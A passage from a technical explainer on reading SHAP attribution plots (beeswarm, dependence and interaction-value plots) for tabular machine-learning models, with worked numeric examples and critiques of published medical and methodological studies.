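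Categorical features such as region or blood type cause a different problem. If an analyst numbers the categories, the plot colours them from blue to red as though they had an order. The usual alternative is to give each category its own yes-or-no column, but this splits one feature into several rows that each look less important. For example, suppose a feature has four equally common categories, and the model adds 1 for two of them and subtracts 1 for the others. As a single feature, its mean absolute attribution is 1. If it is split into four columns, each column's attribution has size 0.75 for the quarter of samples in its category and 0.25 for the rest, which averages 0.375. Another feature with an average of 0.5 would rank below the single feature but above all four columns. Adding the four attributions for each sample before taking absolute values and averaging restores the score of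 1.

### The mortality plot

The best-known beeswarm plot comes from the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues. A national health survey examined Americans between 1971 and 1974, and a later study recorded who had died by 1992. Of the 14,407 people with follow-up data and common measurements, 4,785 had died. Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model with 6,765 small trees on this data. The model outputs the logarithm of a person's relative risk of dying at any given time, so an attribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the risk.

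The paper places the beeswarm beside a bar chart of the mean absolute attributions. The bar for sex shows only that the model relies on that feature. In the beeswarm, the dots for men (blue) lie to the right of those for women (red), so the model gives men a higher risk. The colours reflect only how the dataset codes sex.

Many of the rows for medical tests have a dense pile near zero and a long, thin tail to the right. Most people's results barely change their predicted risk, while a few people's results raise it greatly. A bar chart cannot show this difference, because a common small effect and a rare large one can have the same average. In the table's example of 1,000 people, the rare feature is a condition that affects 5% of them and adds 2 to the logarithm of their risk.

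| Feature | Attributions | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.19 for 500 people, 0.19 for 500 | 0.19 |
| Rare | −0.10 for 950 people, 1.90 for 50 | 0.19 |

The two bars would have the same length, but an attribution of 0.19 raises a person's risk by 21%, while an attribution of 1.90 multiplies it by 6.7. A doctor whose patient is in the tail needs to know about the rare feature, regardless of how it ranks.

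Lundberg and colleagues observe that the tails from rare effects always stretch to the right. They conclude that many different medical problems can lead to an unusually early death, while few things lead to an unusually long life. This is a fair description of the model, but the choice of features may contribute to the pattern. Doctors use most medical tests to look for disease, so a dataset of test results has few features that could reveal an unusually good prognosis.

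### Dots that belong to the same person

Each person has one dot in every row, but the plot doesn't show which dots belong to the same person. Two attribution tables can therefore produce the same plot and describe very different predictions. For example, suppose a model computes x1 + x2, and each feature equals +1 or −1 equally often. Each feature's attribution is then its own value. In dataset A the two features are always equal, so each prediction is +2 or −2, while in dataset B they are always opposite, so every prediction is 0.

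| Sample | A: feature 1 | A: feature 2 | A: prediction | B: feature 1 | B: feature 2 | B: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For both datasets, each row of the plot has two red dots at 1 and two blue dots at −1. Yet the predictions in dataset A range from −2 to 2, while every prediction in dataset B is 0.

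The same ambiguity affects the long tails in the mortality plot. If two rows each have 50 dots far to the right, the dots could represent 100 people with one serious risk factor each or 50 people with both. If each factor has an attribution of 1.9, having one would multiply a person's risk by about 6.7, and having both would multiply it by about 45.

Interactions are also hard to see. In the model x1·x2, with independent features, each attribution is x1·x2/2. The row for feature 1 has one red and one blue dot at each of ½ and −½. The mixed colours suggest that the effect of x1 depends on another feature, but they don't show that it is x2. In a model with 79 features, it could be any of the other 78.

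Mixed colours can also appear without any interaction. If a model adds x² to its prediction and x is equally often −1, 0 or 1, the attribution is ⅓ for both −1 and 1 and −⅔ for 0. Red and blue dots then pile up together on the right because the effect is U-shaped. Dots that share a feature value but are spread out horizontally are better evidence of an interaction, because interventional SHAP gives everyone with the same value the same attribution when the model has no interactions. This is easy to check for a yes-or-no feature, which has only two colours, but for a feature such as age it is hard to tell whether two similar shades of purple represent the same value.

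### Importance and direction

U-shaped effects also show that a feature can be important without having an overall direction. *φ-Table* gives a short proof, using a model of the form

f = a·(x1² − E[x1²]) + c·x2

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x1 is distributed symmetrically around 0. The model is additive, so the attributions are the two terms themselves. Making a large enough puts feature 1 first in the ranking. But if we fit a straight-line formula to the model's output, the coefficient of x1 is proportional to E[x1·f] = a·E[x1³]. This is zero, because each positive value of x1³ has an equally likely negative counterpart. The coefficient of x2 is c.

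If both features are normally distributed, a = c = 1 is enough. The mean absolute attributions are then 0.97 for feature 1 and 0.80 for feature 2, although only feature 2 has a direction. A beeswarm plot would show this, unlike a bar chart, because the row for feature 1 would have both red and blue dots in its right tail. The paper's criticism is mainly aimed at rankings by mean absolute attribution, like the one in a bar chart.

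To remedy this, it proposes a table that adds a direction to each feature in the ranking. The procedure selects the features with the largest mean absolute attributions and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions, with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each row of the table gives a feature's importance and its regression coefficient, with a confidence interval and p-value. If the interval includes zero, the direction is ambiguous. The table also reports how much the coefficients change when the regression is refitted to resampled data, and the regression's fidelity, the share of the variance in the model's predictions that it reproduces.

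One example uses a random forest that predicts house prices in California. The table below shows the three most important features.

| Feature | Importance | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second but has no clear direction, while latitude ranks third and has a strong negative coefficient. The regression's fidelity is 0.765, so almost a quarter of the variance in the predictions is missing from this summary.

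The paper's first experiment uses simulated data in which some features have linear effects and others act through a symmetric curve or an interaction. Over 100 repetitions, 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. The regression always found the correct sign for the linear features, but it also gave a strong direction to about 7% of the features that had none.

Another experiment tested the confidence intervals on seven real datasets with artificial outcomes. The intervals contained the reference coefficient 97% to 100% of the time for six datasets, but only 75% for the California data. The high figures are less impressive than they look because the reference coefficients came from the full sample, which presumably included the data used to fit the regression, so the estimated and reference coefficients would tend to agree.

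With the datasets' original outcomes, the results varied widely. In a model of power plant output, every top-ranked feature had a clear direction and the regression's fidelity was 0.98. In a model of bicycle rentals, 36% of the top-ranked features had an ambiguous direction and the fidelity was 0.40.

The paper acknowledges that its p-values don't account for using the same data to choose which features enter the table. It also covers only models that predict a number and leaves classifiers for future work. The intervals shrink as the analyst explains more samples, so even a tiny slope eventually counts as a clear direction. A clear direction can also hide a U-shape. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the best straight line through x² slopes upwards, even though raising x from −1 to 0 lowers the output.

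Correlated features make the coefficients harder to interpret, because each coefficient describes one feature's effect with the other selected features held fixed. In the paper's example of heating needs, the selected features include a building's surface area, roof area and compactness. An architect can't change the surface area of a building of a given volume without also changing its compactness, so the separate coefficients don't describe changes anyone could make.

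### Two medical papers from 2026

Medical researchers often publish beeswarm plots, and two recent papers show how easy it is to confuse importance with direction. Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease*, studied American hospital records representing 88,875 stays, of which 4.7% ended in death. They trained an XGBoost model and drew a beeswarm plot from 5,000 randomly chosen records. Sampling saves computation, but it leaves few dots for rare or extreme values. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only about five red dots.

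The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, in which difficulty swallowing was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.57). The same feature ranked among the most important in the XGBoost model. Importance scores have no sign, so a feature that strongly lowers predicted risk can rank as high as one that raises it. The two models may therefore agree, although Alkam and colleagues call the results a discrepancy and suggest that complex interactions explain it. To find out, one has to check whether the red dots for swallowing difficulty lie to the left or right of zero.

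In the other paper, *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict deaths among 752 children with sepsis, 127 of whom died. Their model uses seven features, narrowed down from 26 clinical variables. They published a bar chart, a beeswarm plot and dependence plots, and they warn readers not to interpret the attributions as causal or protective effects. They also filled in missing measurements before training, so some of the colours in the beeswarm plot represent estimates.

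One of the seven features is PaO₂, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. Chen and colleagues explain its importance by noting that sepsis can impair oxygenation, which suggests that values should be low in the children who died. In their data, however, the median was higher in children who died (150 mmHg) than in survivors (131 mmHg), perhaps because the sickest children received extra oxygen. The explanation therefore fits the data poorly, which a ranking alone would not reveal. The colours of the PaO₂ dots would show which values raise the model's predicted risk.

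### How people read SHAP plots

Experiments suggest that even specialists often misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used the `shap` package, and six used a generalized additive model with plots of its curves. The researchers set up six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average, to imitate badly filled-in missing values.

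The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that the same employer appeared under three different names. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Each person saw plots from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who used SHAP answered factual questions about the plots less accurately than those who used the additive model, and reported more mental effort. Few people in either group could correctly describe what the plots showed.

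The manipulation made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not ignore the content of the plots. But it did not significantly change how ready for use they thought the model was. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it as ready.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested whether such tools help at all. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, they randomly assigned 119 practitioners to one of five versions of a similar task. The control group had to find or write code to explain an ordinary XGBoost model. Two groups had ready-made plots, either from SHAP or from an additive model, and two had interactive tools. People with ready-made plots spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools did not solve the problem, and people found them harder to use.

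The researchers explain these results by suggesting that a plot encourages people to stop at the first plausible answer. The difference in time is weak evidence for this, since writing code takes longer than looking at a finished plot. The difference in accuracy is stronger evidence, though people who struggled may have been more likely to drop out of the control group, which had the hardest task.

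Neither study tested the beeswarm plot on its own. In the 2020 study, participants saw a global summary together with dependence plots and explanations of single predictions. The global SHAP plot in the 2024 experiment showed each feature's average impact. The results give reason to doubt that readers will notice a long tail or a patch of mixed colours without help, but they don't show whether readers draw better or worse conclusions from a beeswarm plot than from a bar chart of the same attributions.

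## Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature, with one dot per sample. The horizontal axis gives the feature's value, which a beeswarm plot shows only by colour, and the vertical axis gives the feature's attribution.

For feature 1 of the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the dots at x1 = 1 have heights of 2 and 0, and the dots at x1 = −1 have heights of 0 and −2. The attribution tends to rise with x1, but samples with the same x1 can have different attributions, depending on x2. Colouring the dots by x2 shows that the attribution rises from −2 to 2 as x1 goes from −1 to 1 when x2 = 1, but is 0 at both values of x1 when x2 = −1.

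The heights also depend on the background data. In an additive model, a new background moves every dot up or down by the same amount. If features interact, the new background can also change the plot's shape. In the running example, the dots move to 3 and 1 on the right and to −1 and −3 on the left when every background sample has x2 = 1.

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) drew dependence plots for a neural network that predicts death within 15 years. They explained its predictions for men aged 62 to 75. Age was a major factor when the background was the general population, which includes many younger people. When the background was older men, the attributions for age were centred on zero.

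### Why dots with the same value have different heights

If the attributions are exact interventional SHAP values, vertical spread at a single feature value can only come from interactions, because the main effect is the same for every sample with that value. In the running example, the dots at x1 = 1 differ only in the half of the interaction effect attributed to x1.

A lack of spread doesn't rule out interactions. In the four-point ring example, every attribution of feature 1 was zero even though the model used the feature and contained an interaction.

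Other kinds of attribution can produce spread in a model with no interactions. Take the additive model x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Observational SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)·x1 − ρ·x2/2

which depends on x2. With ρ = 0.6, dots at the same x1 have a standard deviation of 0.24. Interventional SHAP would put them all on one line.

Path-based Tree SHAP can have the same problem. Suppose a tree outputs the number of symptoms a person has, out of fever and cough, and splits on fever first. Half of people have a fever, half have a cough, and three quarters have both or neither. For people with a cough, the cough's attribution is 0.375 if they also have a fever and 0.625 if they don't, even though a cough always adds 1 to the output.

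Kernel SHAP's sampling error also spreads the dots, but this spread changes when the calculation is repeated, unlike spread from interactions. On a continuous axis, a steep curve can also look like spread. If a model adds 10 points of risk at age 65, people aged 64.9 and 65.1 appear at almost the same horizontal position but very different heights.

### Partial dependence and related plots

Three other plots also show how a model's output varies with one feature.

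- A partial dependence plot shows the average output when the feature is set to z for every sample: PD(z) = E[ f(z, X_rest) ].
- An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one curve per sample. The curve shows the model's output as the feature changes and the sample's other features stay fixed: ICE(z) = f(z, x_rest). The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.
- An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot averages the model's slope among samples whose feature value is close to t, then adds up these averages from the lowest value to z: ALE(z) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ | Xᵢ = t ] dt − constant. The constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

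A tree model's output changes in steps, so it has no useful slope. Software that computes accumulated local effects (ALE) therefore divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each sample in an interval, it calculates how much the output changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. This changes each sample only slightly, while partial dependence can create impossible samples, such as a 20-year-old with 35 years of work experience.

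*On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* combines the first two plots, with a black ICE curve for each patient and a yellow partial dependence curve. The average predicted probability of a high risk of hypertension rises from 0.25 to 0.5 by age 65, then stays level until 100. A reader could not tell from the yellow curve alone whether this holds for every patient.

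In an additive model, all four plots have the same shape. The SHAP dots lie exactly on the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction, and the ICE curves are vertically shifted copies of the partial dependence curve. This is true even if the features are correlated.

If the features are independent but interact, the average height of the SHAP dots at any value of the feature still equals partial dependence minus the average prediction, and ALE gives the same curve up to a constant. Partial dependence and ALE show only this average, while the SHAP dots also show the spread around it. For the model x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, both curves are flat at zero. The SHAP dots for x1 have a height of x1·x2/2, so they spread out as x1 moves away from 0, and at x1 = 2 their standard deviation is 1.

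For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues proposed dependence plots in 2018 as a richer alternative to partial dependence. ICE curves would also show the interaction. For the same model, they are straight lines through zero with slope x2, twice as steep as the corresponding lines in the SHAP fan, because SHAP assigns only half of the interaction to feature 1.

### Blood pressure in two medical models

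The best-known dependence plot shows systolic blood pressure in the mortality model. According to Lundberg and colleagues, it reproduces a rise in risk, starting between 120 and 140 mmHg, that doctors already knew about. At 180 mmHg, the attributions range from 0.2 to 0.6 on the log scale, so the same reading multiplies the predicted risk by 1.22 to 1.82, depending on the person.

Colouring the dots by age shows that age accounts for most of this spread. High blood pressure adds more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older people. An older person with high blood pressure can still have a higher total predicted risk than a younger one, because age has its own, much larger attribution. The 2018 paper, which found the same pattern in an earlier model, suggests that high blood pressure is less surprising in old age and may take time to cause fatal complications. The first suggestion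 is closer to how a model might use the reading, while the second is a medical hypothesis that the plot cannot test.

The kidney model predicts whether a patient with chronic kidney disease will reach the final stage of the disease within four years. Its plot shows risk rising once blood pressure passes about 125 mmHg. The vertical spread of the dots seems to come partly from differences in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste that the kidneys should remove. The dataset's 10,745 visits come from only 3,939 patients, so several dots can belong to the same person and the plot may look more precise than it is.

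Colours can suggest the cause of vertical spread, but Lundberg and colleagues point out that confirming it requires SHAP interaction values. The curves also do not show what treatment would achieve. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* likewise treats its SHAP values as explanations of the fitted model, not as evidence of causal effects.

### How software chooses the colours

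With 333 features in the kidney model, an analyst could colour the same plot in 332 ways. The `shap` package can choose automatically in four steps:

1. Sort the samples by the value of the plotted feature.
2. Divide them into groups of up to 50 neighbours, so that samples in a group have similar values.
3. In each group, calculate the correlation between the plotted feature's attribution and the value of every other feature.
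4. Add up the absolute correlations for each candidate and colour the dots by the feature with the largest total.

Sorting removes most of the variation due to the plotted feature itself, and taking absolute values keeps correlations of opposite sign from cancelling. In the running example, feature 1's attribution rises with x2 when x1 = 1 and falls with x2 when x1 = −1.

This method is fast, but it can miss interactions that are far from linear. In the model x1·(x2² − 1) with independent standard normal features, feature 1's attribution depends on x2 at almost every value of x1, but its correlation with x2 is zero. The method can also select a feature that only correlates with the one responsible for the spread. It always selects a feature, even if the spread is only noise, so a plot's colour bar is not evidence that an interaction exists.

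### How correlation bends the plot

When features are correlated, an interaction can appear in a dependence plot as a curve. Consider the model x1·x2 again, but let the two standard normal features have a correlation of r. The average prediction is now r. If we know only one feature, interventional SHAP draws the other independently, so the expected output is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

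φ₁ = ½(0 − r) + ½(x1·x2 − 0) = (x1·x2 − r)/2

Among samples with a given x1, the average of x2 is r·x1. The average height of the dots is therefore

r·(x1² − 1)/2

which is U-shaped if r is positive. The table shows the values for r = 0.8.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average SHAP value | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
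| Standard deviation of SHAP values | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The ALE curve bends because the model's slope in x1 is x2, which tends to be larger when x1 is larger. The curve exactly matches the average SHAP value for this model, but not for every model. For the model x1²·x2, the ALE curve is 2r·x1³/3, while the average SHAP value is r·(x1³ − x1)/2.

As r increases, the dots move closer to the curve. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the spread disappears and the plot is identical to that of the additive model (x1² + x2²)/2. The two models make the same predictions on these data, but their predictions would differ if x1 changed without x2.

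The blood pressure plot may bend in the opposite direction. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure, and the mortality model adds less risk for a high reading in an older person than in a younger one. The dots at the right of the plot may therefore be lower, on average, than they would be from blood pressure's main effect alone.

Such differences can be confusing. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Significant Fibrosis in Steatotic Liver Disease*, Njei and Kanmounye (2026) analysed data on 7,056 American adults. The predicted probability of fibrosis rises gradually with hip circumference in their ICE and partial dependence plots, but the relationship is U-shaped in their SHAP dependence plot. They do not explain the difference. An interaction between hip circumference and a correlated measurement, such as waist circumference, could produce it. So could a difference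 between models, since they trained eight and do not specify whether the plots all describe the same one.

### Changing one person's input

The dots at different feature values in a dependence plot belong to different people, and an attribution contains only part of each interaction. The change in attribution from left to right may therefore differ from how much one person's prediction would change if their feature value changed.

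In the running example, if x1 changes to 1 in the sample (−1, −1), feature 1's attribution is 0 before and after, so the plot shows no effect, but the prediction falls from 0 to −2. The whole change appears in the attribution of feature 2, which falls from 0 to −2 even though x2 stayed the same. The sample's ICE curve would show this drop correctly.

Liu and colleagues made this kind of inference in a 2021 study of cancer trials, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk of death. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use this example to motivate a general result about what can be inferred from one sample's attributions.

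### The impossibility theorems

The main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete if it satisfies local accuracy, so that attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- The method is linear if, in any additive model, each feature's attribution is the same as it would be in a model containing only that feature's curve.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the sample.

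Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the model's output. We can treat this as a test with two possible answers. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models in which the output falls, and its specificity is the lowest among all models in which it rises. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that, for any test that uses only the applicant's attributions,

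specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models can give a feature the same attribution at a point where one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Suppose the only feature, x, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. One model outputs x and the other outputs −x, and both add c to their output when x is more than 0.5 away from zero. At x = 0, both models predict 0, and each has an average output of c/2, so the attribution is −c/2 in both. Changing c can make this shared attribution any number.

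The same construction works with more features, because a model can ignore all but one of them. That feature's attribution is then the prediction minus the average prediction, by completeness and linearity.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption about the data is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least one background sample lies outside the range of changes that interests the user. If the whole background lies inside that range, the theorem doesn't apply, which is a reason to choose background samples close to the person being explained.

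The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes ones that have either of the two behaviours near the sample and are piecewise linear elsewhere. This holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models. If a model is known to be linear, one can recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its background average.

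The cancer trial does not strictly meet the first assumption, because a trial either applies an eligibility criterion or doesn't. The warning still holds for two-valued features, as x1 in the running example shows.

Finally, the theorem is about one sample's attributions, while a dependence plot uses many samples and can contain much more information. In the one-feature example, the full plot shows the model's curve minus a constant, so a reader can see whether the curve rises or falls at x = 0. Interactions make it harder to recover the model's response for one person, especially if few people in the data have similar values for the other features.

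### How often attributions mislead in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the attribution and the model's slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

For example, let n = 2 and let the background values average 0, with an average square of 0.75. If a = 1, the slope at x = 1 is 1, but the prediction is 0 and the average prediction is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75 even though the output rises with x at that point. Over all values of a, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs about 31% of the time.

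The published condition is incomplete because it requires the average of xⁿ to be between ½ and 1 but doesn't restrict the average of x. If every background value is 0.77, the condition holds for n = 2, yet the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

The researchers also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained 10 networks per dataset and explained 20 samples with each. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether they could use the attributions to identify which direction raised the output and which features the output was most sensitive to.

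SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that examine only the area around a sample, including the model's gradient and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The direction test is harsh on SHAP because it treats a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. That reading fails even for a linear model with a positive weight, where everyone whose feature value is below the background average gets a negative attribution, although raising the feature would raise their output. The result is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but it doesn't show that the values contain no information about direction.

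### Local variants and direct evaluation

One response is to make SHAP itself more local. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) fills in unknown features by adding random noise to the sample's own values instead of drawing values from the whole dataset. It also replaces the expected output with the output's variance, so a feature is important if knowing its value greatly reduces this variance.

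The attributions no longer add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the method isn't complete and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it. Gajewski and colleagues report that it outperforms Kernel SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data. Its attributions depend on how much noise the analyst adds, and they don't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For a linear model with weight w, a feature's attribution is −w² times the variance of its noise, which is the same for w and −w. The method could help to find features that affect a prediction, but a loan applicant couldn't use it to decide whether to raise or lower one.

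Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. They give a test that never raises a false alarm and, with n random evaluations, detects such a change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for 10 features, an estimated 20,000 would be needed to exceed 90%. For a single feature, an ICE curve already contains the evaluations needed.

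## Interaction values

A SHAP interaction value measures how much of one prediction comes from two particular features acting together. In the fever tree, a person with both symptoms has a predicted risk 60 points above average, and each symptom's SHAP value is 30. Knowing only that one of the symptoms is present raises the expected output by 20 points, from 20 to 40. The two symptoms therefore account for 40 points separately, and the remaining 20 appear only when both are known. SHAP values add half of these 20 points to each symptom, while interaction values list them separately. Lundberg and colleagues introduced interaction values for explaining models in 2018, using an index from game theory.

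### From a list of attributions to a matrix

The calculation compares the effect of learning feature i when feature j is already known with its effect when j is unknown:

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ] − [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v is the value function and S is a set of other known features. In the fever tree there are no other features, so the difference is (80 − 40) − (40 − 20) = 20. The SHAP interaction value is half of a weighted average of these differences:

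Φᵢⱼ = ½ Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × ∇ᵢⱼ(S)

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out both i and j. Without the ½, this is the Shapley interaction index. Its weights come from counting orders in which i and j arrive together as one unit, so there are M − 1 items to arrange. The ½ divides the interaction equally between the two features, so Φᵢⱼ = Φⱼᵢ.

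These values fill the off-diagonal entries of a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is what remains of the feature's SHAP value:

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Φᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all other features j. Each row therefore adds up to a SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

In the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the average prediction is 0. For the sample (1, −1), v is 1 when only x1 is known, −1 when only x2 is known and −2 when both are known. The difference ∇ is (−2 + 1) − (1 − 0) = −2, which is split equally between the two off-diagonal entries, so each is −1. The SHAP values are 0 and −2, and subtracting the off-diagonal entry from each gives 1 and −1 on the diagonal. The table shows the matrices for this sample and for (1, 1).

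| | (1, 1): feature 1 | (1, 1): feature 2 | (1, −1): feature 1 | (1, −1): feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The first matrix adds up to 4 and the second to −2, which are the two predictions.

The matrix can account for a change in prediction that a dependence plot does not show. If x1 rises from −1 to 1 in the sample (−1, −1), the prediction falls from 0 to −2, although feature 1's SHAP value is 0 before and after. In the matrix, the main effect of feature 1 rises by 2, and both off-diagonal entries fall from 1 to −1, so the total change is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Counting only the off-diagonal entry in feature 1's row would include just half of the interaction and give a total change of 0.

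### Splitting a dependence plot

Each row adds up to a feature's SHAP value, so one can split the feature's dependence plot into a main-effect plot, which shows its diagonal entries, and one plot for each of its interactions. For each sample, the heights in these plots add up to the height in the dependence plot. In the running example, the dots for x1 = 1 have heights of 2 and 0 in the dependence plot. Their heights are both 1 in the main-effect plot, and 1 and −1 in the interaction plot, so all their vertical spread comes from the interaction with x2.

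Lundberg and colleagues did this for systolic blood pressure in their 2018 mortality model. The main-effect plot had very little vertical spread, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread in the original plot. In 2019, they split the plot for their newer model slightly differently. They removed only the interaction with age, so the first plot still included every other interaction. This again confirmed that age was the main source of the spread, as the colours had suggested.

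In the 2019 model, being a man rather than a woman raises the logarithm of the predicted risk by about 0.6 on average. This multiplies the risk by about 1.8 and has about the same effect as being seven years older. The beeswarm plot shows that men always have the higher risk, but it doesn't show how the gap changes with age. Plotting the interaction value of sex and age against age shows that the gap is largest at about age 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this could reflect men's higher rate of death from cardiovascular disease around that age.

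This plot shows only half of the interaction, so the gap between men and women changes twice as much in the model's predictions as in the plot. The model predicts the logarithm of relative risk, so a gap represents a ratio of risks. For example, if 2% of men and 1% of women die in a year at 60, and 9% and 6% die at 80, the ratio is larger at 60 but the difference in deaths is larger at 80.

In the kidney model, white blood cell count and blood urea nitrogen interact, so a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk of end-stage disease more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. White blood cells are a common marker of inflammation, and Lundberg and colleagues say the result supports the idea that inflammation and high blood urea nitrogen together speed up the loss of kidney function. The support is weak because the plot describes a model fitted to observational data. White blood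 cell counts also rise for other reasons, such as treatment with steroids.

Interactions can also come from the value function. In the earlier example, the tree counts symptoms and splits on fever first, half of people have each symptom, and three quarters have both or neither. Path-based Tree SHAP gives v = 1 with nothing known, 1.75 given a fever, 1.5 given a cough and 2 given both. The off-diagonal entry is therefore −0.125, although the tree only adds its inputs. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so part of their interaction in the mortality model could be an artefact of this kind. Interventional SHAP values would avoid the problem.

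### When the diagonal is not a main effect

In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues describe the diagonal entry as the effect of a feature after removing all interactions. This description is correct for models with only main effects and pairwise interactions, but it can be wrong when three or more features interact.

Let f = 12·x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected output is 0 unless all three features are known, so no feature has a main effect and no pair has an interaction of its own. At (1, 1, 1) the prediction is 12, and each feature's SHAP value is a third of that, or 4.

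For features 1 and 2, the difference ∇ is 0 if feature 3 is unknown and 12 if it is known. The two cases have equal weight, so the average is 6 and each off-diagonal entry is 3. The diagonal entry is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Feature 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The entries correctly add up to 12, but a reader who reads the diagonal entries as main effects would conclude that each feature lowers the prediction on its own.

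The functional decomposition explains the negative entries. A SHAP value includes a 1/t share of every t-feature term that contains the feature. The off-diagonal entries in the feature's row add up to half of the same term, whatever its size. For a pair, both amounts are one half, so nothing is left over. For three features, the off-diagonal entries contain ½ of the term but the SHAP value contains only ⅓, so the diagonal has to make up the difference of −⅙. In general,

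Φᵢᵢ = fᵢ − ⅙ Σ fᵢⱼₖ − ¼ Σ fᵢⱼₖₗ − …

where fᵢ is the feature's main effect and the sums cover its interactions among three features, four features and so on.

A plot of the diagonal entries can show these extra terms. A main effect is the same for every sample with the same feature value, so if the values are exact, any vertical spread comes from interactions among three or more features. In the example, the dots for x1 = 1 are at −2 when x2 and x3 are equal and at 2 when they differ. The 2018 mortality model used trees of depth 3, which can create three-way interactions, so the small spread in its blood pressure plot suggests these interactions were weak for that feature.

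An analyst who only wants the main effect can compute it directly as v({i}) − v(∅). With interventional SHAP, this is the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction.

### Ranking pairs of features

To find the strongest interactions in a dataset, one can average the absolute value of each off-diagonal entry over all samples and rank the pairs. In the running example, this average is 1. The two halves of the interaction together have an average size of 2, and this total is the number to compare with the average size of 1 for each main effect.

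A pair of features can rank high without having an interaction of its own. In the three-way example, every pair has an average of 3. The model 6·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) gives the same averages, but it has three pairwise interactions and no three-way one. The diagonal entries distinguish the two models, because they are always 2 or −2 in the three-way example and always 0 in the pairwise model.

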